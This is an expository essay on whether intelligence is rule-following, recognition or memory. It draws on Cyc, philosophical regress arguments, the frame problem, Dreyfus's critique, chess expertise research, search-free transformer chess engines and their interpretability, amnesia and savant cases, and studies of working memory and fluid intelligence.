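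*Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, counts 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also complains that Cycorp, the company that ran the project, was secretive. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because outsiders had little chance to find out what Cyc could do. A different design might also have worked better. Still, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, a sympathetic account by Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants to combine symbolic AI with neural networks, calls Cyc's founder the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. If a serious attempt lasting four decades failed, hand-written rules are probably a bad way to build common sense.

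### The tortoise who wouldn't draw the conclusion

Some philosophers had argued long before Cyc that no number of rules could be the whole of intelligence. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this third statement but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth statement to connect the first three with the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to infer something instead of adding another statement.

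Gilbert Ryle made a related argument about action in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), against the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly. A chess player, for example, may know many good maxims and think of the wrong one. If thinking of the right one required consulting a rule about which maxims to use, then using that rule well would require another rule, and so on, and the player would never move a piece.

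MYCIN shows how the regress can stop. The program consults its rules about bacteria, but it has no rule for consulting them. The procedures that select and check rules are part of the mechanism, and the computer carries them out. Ryle's argument therefore shows that not every intelligent act comes from consulting a rule, but intelligent acts could still come from a mechanism.

Ryle could object that a fixed mechanism isn't intelligent, so it can't account for the intelligent choice of a rule. But any explanation of intelligence has to end with parts that aren't intelligent, or it leaves some intelligence unexplained. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested dividing a clever job among helpers who are each less clever, then dividing their jobs again, until the remaining jobs are so simple that a machine can do them. We can test whether a given machine chooses its rules well, and MYCIN's mechanism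 chose them well enough to handle meningitis cases.

### Following a rule and fitting one

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagined teaching a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. All his earlier answers fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do.

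A mechanism explains why the pupil writes 1,004, but it doesn't explain why that answer is wrong. If a worn cogwheel makes an adding machine print 1,004, we call it a fault because the designer and the users wanted addition. Wittgenstein's example therefore raises a problem about meaning and correctness, and philosophers still disagree about how to solve it. But it gives no reason to expect machines to be worse than people at continuing a series, since people's past behaviour can also be interpreted in different ways.

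His example also shows why it matters whether someone follows a stated rule or merely behaves as the rule describes. A beginner cooking from a recipe reads each instruction and follows it. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", though few have heard the rule that size comes before colour. Planets move as Kepler's laws describe, but those laws aren't written anywhere in a planet. Likewise, finding a rule that predicts intelligent behaviour doesn't show that the rule is written anywhere in the head.

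In 1972, Newell and Simon described "a strong premonition", quoted by Davis and King, that human mental programs are organised much like production systems, though they admitted they couldn't prove it. Some of their evidence came from reaction times. In one experiment, people memorised a few digits and then had to say whether another digit was among them. Newell's first set of production rules gave the right answers but didn't match the time people took, so he revised the rules until they gave a good simulation. Matching the timing rules out many procedures that give the right answers, but it doesn't rule out a different mechanism with the same timing. Davis and King left open whether the mind works like a production system.

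### Knowing more than we can say

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge. People can pick out a friend's face from thousands but can't say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he pointed out that cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on their speed and angle of lean. Most cyclists don't know they do this, and telling a beginner this rule wouldn't prevent a fall.

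Someone else may be able to state what a skilled person knows but can't put into words. An engineer can use equations like Polanyi's in a device that balances a bicycle. With help, experts can also state some knowledge that they can't state unprompted. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* describes how the program's developers, who weren't medical experts, extracted "nuggets" of knowledge from doctors one at a time by getting them to justify their questions and decisions. The doctors could then read and criticise the resulting rules.

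Written rules never got very far in recognising faces. Neural networks succeeded because they learn from examples, so nobody had to describe a face to them. Polanyi was right that much knowledge is hard to put into words, but that doesn't mean machines can't have it, because they don't have to get all their knowledge from descriptions.

In principle, someone could still write out a trained network as if-then rules. In one common design, each unit outputs zero if its total is negative and passes the total on unchanged if it is positive. Once we know which units are at zero, the rest of the network reduces to a single formula made of multiplications and additions. The network is therefore equivalent to a list of rules of the form "if these units are at zero, use this formula". For a network with 300 such units, the list could have up to

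2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ rules,

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and large language models have far more than 300 units. Most of these combinations may never occur, but nobody could write down the rest or learn anything by reading them.

Trained networks are strong evidence against the narrow conception if "rules" means explicit statements that someone could write down and consult. A network can recognise faces or write grammatical English without anyone having supplied such statements, even if researchers can sometimes find rule-like mechanisms inside it afterwards. But if "rules" means any definite procedure, networks are no evidence against the conception, because all they do is carry out a definite procedure. Someone who says that AI "just follows rules" is right in this second sense, but is then saying no more than that it computes.

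### The bomb on the wagon

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to use logic to work out what its actions would do. A rule might state that painting a block makes it red, but the program also needs to conclude that painting the block doesn't move it or change the colour of the table. With 100 possible actions and 50 properties of the world, there are 5,000 combinations, and it would be impractical to write a rule for each when nothing changes in nearly all of them.

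One remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that a simple version of this rule allows wrong conclusions. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment and fires it at a man. We expect the gun to stay loaded and the man to die. But the rule equally allows the gun to somehow become unloaded during the wait and the man to live, because each story contains one exception to things staying as they are. Logicians later found better methods. In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed giving each property one statement that lists everything that can change it, so that 50 statements can replace thousands. This version of the problem is largely solved for a world whose actions and effects someone can list in advance.

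The broader version concerns relevance. Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is also on the wagon. The robot had this information but didn't infer that pulling the wagon would move the bomb too. The designers build a second robot that checks all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They design a third to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

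The story is a good argument against building a robot that must examine each fact before setting it aside, but not against every mechanism. People don't have to dismiss the wallpaper, because it never comes to mind. A mechanism could similarly retrieve the relevant facts without examining the rest, and training may produce one without anybody listing what is relevant. A language model can easily explain what is wrong with the first robot's plan, but this is weak evidence, because Dennett's story has been reprinted and discussed many times and the model may have memorised it. However, language models also give sensible answers about a great many ordinary situations for which no one wrote a list of relevant facts, which Cyc's approach never achieved. Like people, they still miss things that matter, so they haven't solved the problem if solving it means always finding what is relevant, which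 no system with limited time could do.

### What Dreyfus got right

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and then in a series of books. He argued that researchers needed to test two assumptions they were treating as settled: that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information, and that all knowledge can be put into formal statements. In his view, people mostly cope with situations without consulting rules. They rely on skills and expectations that come from having a body, wanting things and growing up in a culture. Explicit statements, he thought, make sense only against that background.

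Dreyfus was right that progress would be slower than AI researchers predicted. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Neither had happened by 1967, and chess took another thirty years. Dreyfus also recognised the problem that common sense posed for AI two decades before Cyc began, at a time when many AI researchers treated him with contempt.

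In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that rule-based programs could become competent but couldn't match real experts, who rely on intuition. MYCIN's results are hard to reconcile with that, at least for choosing antibiotics from a written summary. The brothers could answer that the people who wrote the summaries had supplied the background understanding.

Later systems have undermined a larger part of his case. Dreyfus was more interested in neural networks than in symbolic AI, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had something like our bodies and needs. Language models have neither, yet they can discuss a family quarrel or a badly planned dinner party in detail and usually pick out what matters. A defender of Dreyfus can reasonably say that they got this background second-hand, from text written by people who do have bodies.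 Even so, a machine can acquire much of the background without living a human life, which Dreyfus had given strong reasons to doubt.

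## How much of expert skill is recognition, and how much is search?

Herbert Simon agreed with his critic Dreyfus that experts rely on intuition, but he thought he could explain it. In a 1992 article, he wrote that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. He concluded, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) quotes and endorses this passage. If Simon was right, intuition, which seems the most mysterious part of expertise, needs only recognition and memory from the narrow conception's list.

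In the same article, *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon wrote that people solve problems through both recognition and "selective heuristic search", search guided by rules of thumb. How much each contributes is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from chess.

### Five seconds at the board

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published experiments in which chess players saw a position from a real game for a few seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, report that masters rebuilt the board almost perfectly, while weaker players could replace only about half the pieces. Masters did better because they knew the arrangements that come up in games, not because they had better memories in general. When later researchers, including William Chase and Simon in 1973, arranged the same pieces at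 random, most of the masters' advantage vanished.

Chase and Simon proposed that a master remembers chunks, familiar groups of pieces that the mind handles as single units. A castled king behind its row of pawns might be one. Suppose a novice and a master can each hold six items in working memory. If the novice's items are single pieces and the master's are groups of four, the novice will put back six pieces and the master 24. Chase and Simon looked for the boundaries between chunks by timing the pauses as players put pieces back, and by counting chess relations, such as one piece defending another, between pieces placed in succession.

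Two of the theory's detailed predictions did not match Chase and Simon's results. It predicted that masters would recall larger chunks but not more of them, whereas the master they tested recalled more chunks as well as larger ones. It also predicted that masters would have a small advantage on random boards, because a few familiar groups turn up by chance, but Chase and Simon found no such advantage. Gobet and Simon did find it in 1996, when they pooled a new experiment with the earlier ones. The theory deserves some credit for predicting an effect too small for the first experiments to detect.

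Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about 10,000 hours to learn them, which averages five to ten patterns an hour.

Rebuilding a position is a different task from finding a good move in it. To explain how players find moves, Simon supposed that they learn to associate chunks with moves. For example, a certain pawn formation around the enemy king might bring to mind a bishop sacrifice. Such a link has the same condition-and-action form as MYCIN's rules, although the player may never have put it into words. On this account, the player first works the idea out slowly and later recalls it.

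Strong players find good moves fast. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy cite an experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. They also cite a finding that results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, share 81% of their variance with ratings from games at about three minutes a move. Players therefore rank in nearly the same order in fast and slow chess. But everyone may improve by a similar amount with more time, so the finding doesn't show that slow thinking adds little. A grandmaster can also look a few moves ahead in five seconds, so even fast play may involve some search.

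### Parts or wholes

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages in becoming an expert. Novices apply rules that ignore context. Advanced beginners start to notice features that depend on context, and competent performers plan deliberately. Proficient performers grasp the situation intuitively but still reason about what to do. Experts no longer need to reason in routine situations and "do what normally works". The Dreyfuses claimed that an expert sees a chess position as a whole that nobody can analyse into parts.

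Some critics had a good objection to Simon's theory. A real position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, and the theory didn't explain how the player chooses one. Other critics said that chunks of a few pieces were too small to represent strategic ideas. Neil Charness found in 1976 that players could still rebuild a position after doing another task that should have pushed it out of working memory.

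Gobet and Simon responded with the template theory, which holds that chunks that recur often can grow into templates, larger patterns with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. After a popular opening, for example, most of the pieces stand on the same squares in game after game, so the core can hold those, while a slot records where a particular knight has gone. In the theory's computer model, CHREST, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a quarter of a second. Someone who recognises a template can therefore store a whole position in long-term memory in a few seconds, where an interruption won't erase it.

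CHREST learns its patterns by scanning master games. With a network of 300,000 nodes, it recalled 85% of the pieces in briefly shown positions, compared with 90% for human masters. It also reproduces masters' eye movements, with an average pause of 272 milliseconds compared with their 260. Gobet helped to devise the theory, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Still, a program that comes this close to masters' behaviour is better evidence than the mostly anecdotal support the Dreyfus brothers gave for their view. It suggests that an expert's impression of the whole board can be built out of parts.

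Gobet and Chassy make several other objections to the brothers' account. People can be expert in one part of a field and clumsy in another, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of stages. Expertise doesn't always replace abstract thought with concrete perception, since experienced physicists think about problems more abstractly than novices do. The brothers' claim that programs without intuition can't match real experts failed for chess in 1997, when Deep Blue, a computer that relied on search, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. That result doesn't show how Kasparov chose his own moves.

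The brothers' case is weakest on deliberate thought. They described an international master who more than held his own against a slightly weaker player while adding up numbers read out to him. They gave few details, and controlled experiments with more players found that people choose substantially worse moves when a second task occupies their attention. Intuition can also fail in endings that textbooks consider easy. One study compared grandmasters' play with a database of perfect moves in the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The grandmasters took, on average, four times as long to win as necessary, and in many cases would only have drawn.

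Gobet also tested what recognition could do by itself. In 1994 he and Peter Jansen built CHUMP, a program that learned to associate chunks with the moves masters had played. In a new position, it chose a move by a vote among the chunks it recognized, which answers the objection about conflicting chunks. CHUMP did better in positions that required general judgement than in those that required exact calculation. But it couldn't look ahead, and it played weak chess. The natural conclusion at the time was that recognition suggests moves and an expert needs search to check them.

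### Fires, babies and share prices

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, found that commanders of firefighting crews also combine recognition with search. They usually thought of only one option before acting, although he had expected them to compare two. Experience brought a plausible plan to mind, and the commander imagined carrying it out in that building. If the plan seemed likely to fail, he changed it or went on to the next one that occurred to him. Bringing a plan to mind is recognition, and imagining it carried out is a short search, even if it covers only one possibility at a time.

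Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and he and Klein expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the person must have had the chance to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some noticed dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, and at first couldn't explain how. Interviewers eventually identified the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Share trading doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

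Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to examine them, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

A false intuition feels the same as a true one. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at top universities such as MIT gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. They could all do the sum that would have exposed the mistake, but many didn't do it.

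In some fields, a formula that imitates an expert's judgements is more accurate than the expert. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula that predicted their judgements from the test's 11 scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they modelled. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation: people judge inconsistently, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. The clinicians' experience was useful, since the formulas were derived from it, but the clinicians would have used it better by calculating.

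Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well. Its rules never change, players soon find out whether they have won, and Kahneman and Klein count it among the few activities in which a master never meets a new kind of challenge. Doctors do meet new kinds of challenges, so chess probably makes recognition look more powerful than it is in most other work.

### Switching search off

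Psychologists can limit how much a human player looks ahead by cutting the thinking time or adding a distraction, but they can't stop it entirely. With a chess program, researchers can remove the search and see how well the program plays without it.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single computer 24 years. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the values.

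The network takes a position and one possible move, and outputs probabilities for 128 ranges of winning chance. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest average winning chance. It never tries out a sequence of moves and replies.

In blitz games against people on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes, the new network reached an Elo rating of 2895. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. CHUMP also relied on recognition without search, but its weak play reflected its own limitations rather than those of the approach. The new network trained on vastly more examples and learned the value of every legal move, while CHUMP learned only which moves masters had chosen.

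The network plays very strong fast chess, but its rating depends on its opponents. It was rated 2895 against people and only 2299 against other programs on the same website. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs may exploit the network's occasional blunders more severely, and that the two groups play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable. The network also tended to switch between different ways of winning when several moves all had a winning chance above 99%, so the researchers let Stockfish confirm the position and choose among the top five moves. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, because online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

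### What 400 simulations are worth

Ruoss and colleagues also tested two other programs, Leela Chess Zero and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, with and without search. Each program uses two network outputs, a policy that gives every legal move a probability of being the right one and a value that estimates who is winning. During search, the program repeatedly follows a promising line of play to a position it hasn't evaluated yet, gets the network's estimate of that position, and uses it to update its ratings of the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a simulation. The program runs more simulations on moves that have done well so far and on moves that the policy rates highly.

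If one player is rated d points above another, the standard Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The ratings below come from a tournament between the programs. The researchers calculated them with a variant of the Elo method, so the expected scores are approximate.

| What the program uses without search | Rating without search | Rating with 400 simulations | Difference | Expected score of the searching version |
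|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 2858 | 566 | 96% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 2470 | 693 | 98% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 2858 | 440 | 93% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 2470 | 478 | 94% |

So Leela with search should score about 96 points out of 100 against its own policy alone. The value-only versions do somewhat better than the policies, perhaps partly because they evaluate the position after each legal move and so look one move ahead.

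Leela's search depends on its network, so the program's strength can't be split into 566 points from search and 2292 from recognition. With 30 legal moves for each side, there are already 900 combinations of one move and one reply, more than 400 simulations can cover. Those simulations would be of very little use without the network, which directs them to the few lines worth examining and judges the positions at the end of them.

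The network's mistakes also show why a small search helps so much. Miłosz and colleagues studied a transformer from the Leela project that chooses its move in a single forward pass. When it failed a chess puzzle, the correct move was its second choice in 71% of cases, so searching its top few candidates has a good chance of finding the right move. Klein's fire commanders checked their plans for much the same reason, although they needed to consider even fewer options.

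### Where the skill came from

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had not memorised its answers. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct, and only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in the training data. The training set contained about 57 values for each of the network's weights, far too many to store one by one. The overlap with the training data was higher, at 14.7%, in a separate test set of positions from real games, but the shared positions were mostly from the first few moves, and nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

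Finding the most similar stored position and copying its answer would be a poor way for the network to play chess, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. The similarity that matters is in which pieces attack, defend and block one another, and the network has to compute that from where the pieces stand. There is some evidence that this takes several steps. In tests on smaller networks with the same number of weights, those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles respectively, while those with 8, 16 or 32 layers all solved around 80%. It is hard to see why extra layers, which run one after another, would matter so much if the network were only looking up answers in a stored list.

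So it is mostly right that recognition, in this richer sense, is enough to play strong chess. Engines that search are still better, though. Stockfish, the engine the network learned from, had a tournament rating of 2711 at 50 milliseconds per move against the network's 2299, which corresponds to an expected score of about 91% for Stockfish.

Recognition alone does not explain where the skill comes from. Every value in the training data came from an engine that searched, so the network's ability to judge a position in a single pass depends on 24 years of computer time spent looking ahead. Leela's developers similarly trained its transformer to predict which moves a search would examine most. The word "amortized" in the title of Ruoss and colleagues' paper refers to doing the search once, for training, and using the results in every game. In Simon's account, human masters likewise first worked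 out through slow problem solving the answers that now come to mind at once.

Miłosz and colleagues came closer to training without search. They had Leela's transformer play against itself without search and adjusted its weights according to the results. The best version gained only about 17 rating points, and it started from a network already trained with search, so the result doesn't show how strong a network could become if search played no part in its training. They also trained a copy on puzzles alone. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its chess rating fell by about 260 points. Puzzles always contain a winning trick, whereas most positions in a game don't, so success on puzzles is only a rough guide to playing strength.

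### The mate that came second

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied how the same Leela transformer arrives at a move. They approximated its layers with simpler components that split the activity into features. These are recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". They could then weaken a feature or copy it to another square and see how the move probabilities changed.

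The main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn next to the black king with the queen, which a bishop supports from a distance. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a weaker move, a pawn taking a knight with check, and 26.1% to a different capture by the queen.

Some of the computation behind the 28.8% used two facts that a chess teacher would mention when explaining the mate, that the bishop protects the queen and that the rook can't take it. Three features carried the information that the bishop controls the square where the queen would land. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. Another feature marked the squares that the black rook defends. It was active on the square of the black knight, which stands in the rook's way, and inactive on the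 pawn behind it. When the researchers copied it onto the pawn, as if the rook defended that too, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

One of White's pawns, on the other side of the queen, made the network less likely to choose the mating move, even though the pawn plays no part in the mate. When the researchers removed it, the move's probability rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. They suggest that the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence. To test one step in this explanation, they suppressed a feature connected with exchanging queens, but this raised the move's probability by less than four percentage points, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

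This is a single position, and such failures are rare. Miłosz and colleagues found that the same network chose correctly in 99.94% of positions with a mate in one. Its accuracy fell to 92.6% for mates in three and 58% for mates in five. A simple search would never miss a mate in one, with or without an irrelevant pawn nearby, because it would try each legal move and check whether Black had any reply.

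Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move had about 13 in common on average, and only about three when the network rated one move far above the other. The network seems to evaluate rival moves in parallel within a single forward pass, through largely separate computations. Miłosz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a Leela network also represents good moves further ahead. If so, turning off the search program doesn't remove all lookahead, because training may have built some into the network.

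In this kind of skill, recognition is therefore carried out by computation. The network recognises a mating position in the sense that it responds immediately, based on past examples, and it does so by computing which pieces attack, defend and block one another. The best-developed theory of human chess players also explains recognition as computation, at least as CHREST implements it, since CHREST recognises a chunk by running a series of tests on the pieces in view. Search is computation too, but it differs from recognition in that the work happens during the game, on the actual position, where it can still expose a mistake.

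## In people, is intelligence more than memory?

If intelligence were mostly memory, people who lost their memory would lose most of their intelligence, and people with extraordinary memories would be extraordinarily intelligent. Amnesic patients and people with unusual memories provide better evidence on this than chess masters, who can't settle the question because their memory for positions depends on what they know about chess.

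### Amnesia and IQ

In 1953, when Henry Molaison (H.M.) was 27, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including part of the hippocampus, which helps form lasting memories. For the rest of his life he could form almost no new lasting memories of events. Yet *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* (MacKay, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 to 72. IQ tests compare people with others their own age, and the average score is 100. Molaison did better than about 86% of his age group at 44 and 79% at 71 to 72.

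A French patient, KA, shows an even clearer gap. His brain was short of oxygen around birth, and his hippocampus is less than half the normal size. Jonin, Calia and colleagues (2019) report in *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* that he often repeats himself without realising it and can't find his way in unfamiliar places. His IQ was 97, but he scored 53 on a memory scale that also has an average of 100, lower than about 999 people in 1,000. On a test of reasoning about patterns, he did better than 63% of people.

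So people can reason well about a problem in front of them even if they can't form lasting memories of what happens to them. But an IQ question takes a few minutes at most, and most of what the person needs is on the page. Learning a profession or following up a scientific idea takes months or years, and someone who forgets each day's work can't do either. H.M. needed care for the rest of his life.

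He also kept other kinds of memory. He still had most of what he had learned before the operation, including language and arithmetic, and he could hold information in working memory for as long as he attended to it. The psychologist Brenda Milner described how he once remembered the number 584 for 15 minutes by working out that the digits add up to 17, that taking away the 8 leaves 9, and that 9 splits into 5 and 4. Soon afterwards he had forgotten both the number and that anyone had asked him to remember it.

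KA had no such store of earlier knowledge, because his brain damage dates from birth. He still learned facts, and did better than 75% of people on a test of general knowledge. His working memory was also somewhat impaired, with scores of 84 and 77 on two measures. His case shows that someone can acquire ordinary knowledge while remembering very little of what happens to him, but not that anyone can reason without knowledge.

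An IQ score can also miss some of the effects of amnesia. MacKay and colleagues compared H.M. with people of similar IQ, education and background, and found that he left out more words and put more of them in the wrong order without correcting himself. For example, he said, "He's talking on the to somebody". He had no trouble retrieving words of any type. MacKay and colleagues think the operation damaged his ability to form new sentence structures, and that he compensated by stringing simple statements together with words like "and". If they are right, the brain systems that form new memories also help people put familiar words together in new ways.

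### Memorisers and calculators

Some people remember or calculate exceptionally well without being exceptionally intelligent. Alexander Luria, a Russian psychologist, spent decades studying Solomon Shereshevsky, a newspaper reporter who could repeat long lists years after hearing them. Shereshevsky turned each item into a vivid mental image. Luria once gave him a table of numbers whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6 and so on. Shereshevsky memorised it image by image, with great effort, and didn't notice the pattern that made most of that effort unnecessary.

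An ordinary person can acquire a memory like this for one kind of material. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student of average intelligence, S.F., who practised repeating strings of random digits. After about 230 hours, he could repeat 79 digits, up from seven. S.F. was a keen runner, and he coded groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became a near-record time for the mile. When the researchers gave him letters, he could repeat only about six. He had learned a method for remembering digits, but his working memory was no larger. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues found in 2003 that ten outstanding memorisers, most of them competitors at the World Memory Championships, did no better on tests of intellectual ability than a comparison group. Nearly all the memorisers used an ancient technique of placing items along an imagined route.

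Savants are people with a disability, often autism, who have one ability far above their others. Kim Peek, who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*, memorised thousands of books, but his IQ was 87 and he depended on his father for everyday tasks such as dressing. Oliver Sacks described twins with IQs of about 60 who could name the day of the week for any date across 80,000 years but couldn't reliably add or subtract.

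The twins couldn't have memorised 80,000 years of dates one by one, but they didn't need to. A year can start on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year, so there are only 14 possible calendars. The sequence of calendars repeats every 400 years, because 400 years contain 146,097 days, which is exactly 20,871 weeks. Other calendar calculators seem to generalise, though only within the calendar, by using regularities like these, often without being able to state them.

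These cases are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that intelligence is a good memory plus quick calculation. They are weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim, because a defender can say that the twins had plenty of one of the four operations but too little of the others, or that the operations were poorly arranged. IQ tests may also underestimate some savants, especially those who speak very little.

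### The strongest case for reduction

Shereshevsky and Peek had remarkable long-term memories. The best argument for reducing intelligence to memory, however, concerns working memory, and it starts from tests given to thousands of ordinary people.

Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, tested four groups with a total of 2,144 people, giving each person several tests of reasoning and several of working memory. One of the memory tests presented statements such as A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8, and asked for the value of each letter. A person has to remember that C is 8 to find that B is 4, then remember that B is 4 to find that A is 2.

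When two measures have a correlation of 1, they fall exactly on a straight line, so each can be predicted perfectly from the other. A correlation of 0 means that a straight line does not help to predict either measure from the other. Correlations between single tests tend to understate the link between the abilities behind them, because every score also reflects luck and skills specific to that test. Someone good at mental arithmetic, for instance, has an advantage on the letter problem. Researchers therefore give several tests of each ability and estimate what those tests have in common. The correlation between the two common parts is called a latent correlation. Kyllonen and Christal found latent correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory and reasoning.

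They also found that reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge, while working memory was more closely related to speed.

Fifteen years later, Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and put the average correlation at only 0.479. In a reply that year, Michael Kane and colleagues looked only at 14 data sets with latent correlations between working memory and fluid intelligence or reasoning, and found a median of 0.72. In another, Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's data and arrived at 0.85.

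Much of the disagreement comes from what each group was correlating. Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between individual tests. They corrected for random error, but this doesn't remove skills peculiar to each test. Suppose that, after correction for luck, 60% of the differences in scores on every test reflect the ability it shares with other tests of its kind, and that the two shared abilities correlate at 0.8. The correlation between one test of each kind would then be

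√0.6 × 0.8 × √0.6 = 0.48.

So an average correlation of 0.48 between tests is compatible with a correlation of 0.8 between abilities. The 60% is invented, but it shows how both correlations could be right. The groups also chose different tests, and some looked at general intelligence while others looked at reasoning alone. Latent correlations in the 14 data sets ranged from 0.41 to 1.00, so the choice of tests and people evidently affects the result a great deal.

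The latent figures are more relevant to whether working memory is intelligence, but they can be too high if the tests overlap in content. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, point out that Kyllonen and Christal measured both abilities partly with arithmetic. One of the reasoning questions asked for the average length of a workday, given 16½ hours of work over five days. People who are good at arithmetic would do well on both sets of tests, whatever the size of their working memory.

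### What a correlation of 0.72 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for. With Kane's median,

0.72² ≈ 0.52,

so working memory and fluid intelligence share about half their variation. Someone who knew nothing about a person except that the average IQ is 100 would typically miss that person's score by about 15 points. Knowing the person's working memory capacity exactly would reduce this to about 10 points. The other estimates give very different shares, from about 23% for 0.48 to 72% for 0.85.

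Wilhelm, Thelen and Schmiedek (2025), in *We are talking about WM as a broad ability factor!*, make the latest case that working memory and fluid intelligence are nearly identical. They reanalysed tests of 1,272 people and found that a single working memory ability had a nearly perfect relation to fluid intelligence. But a statistical model that treated the two as exactly the same fitted the data worse. They give several reasons why the two might differ slightly. Working memory tests always involve some time pressure. Some reasoning tests draw on other knowledge, since vocabulary helps with verbal analogies and familiarity with numbers helps with number series. Reasoning tests may also require people to form a new concept, which working memory tests don't.

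That last difference may be small in tests but large elsewhere. Reasoning tests present a well-defined puzzle with a few possible answers. If a test instead asked people to work out what the problem was, their scores might correlate less with working memory.

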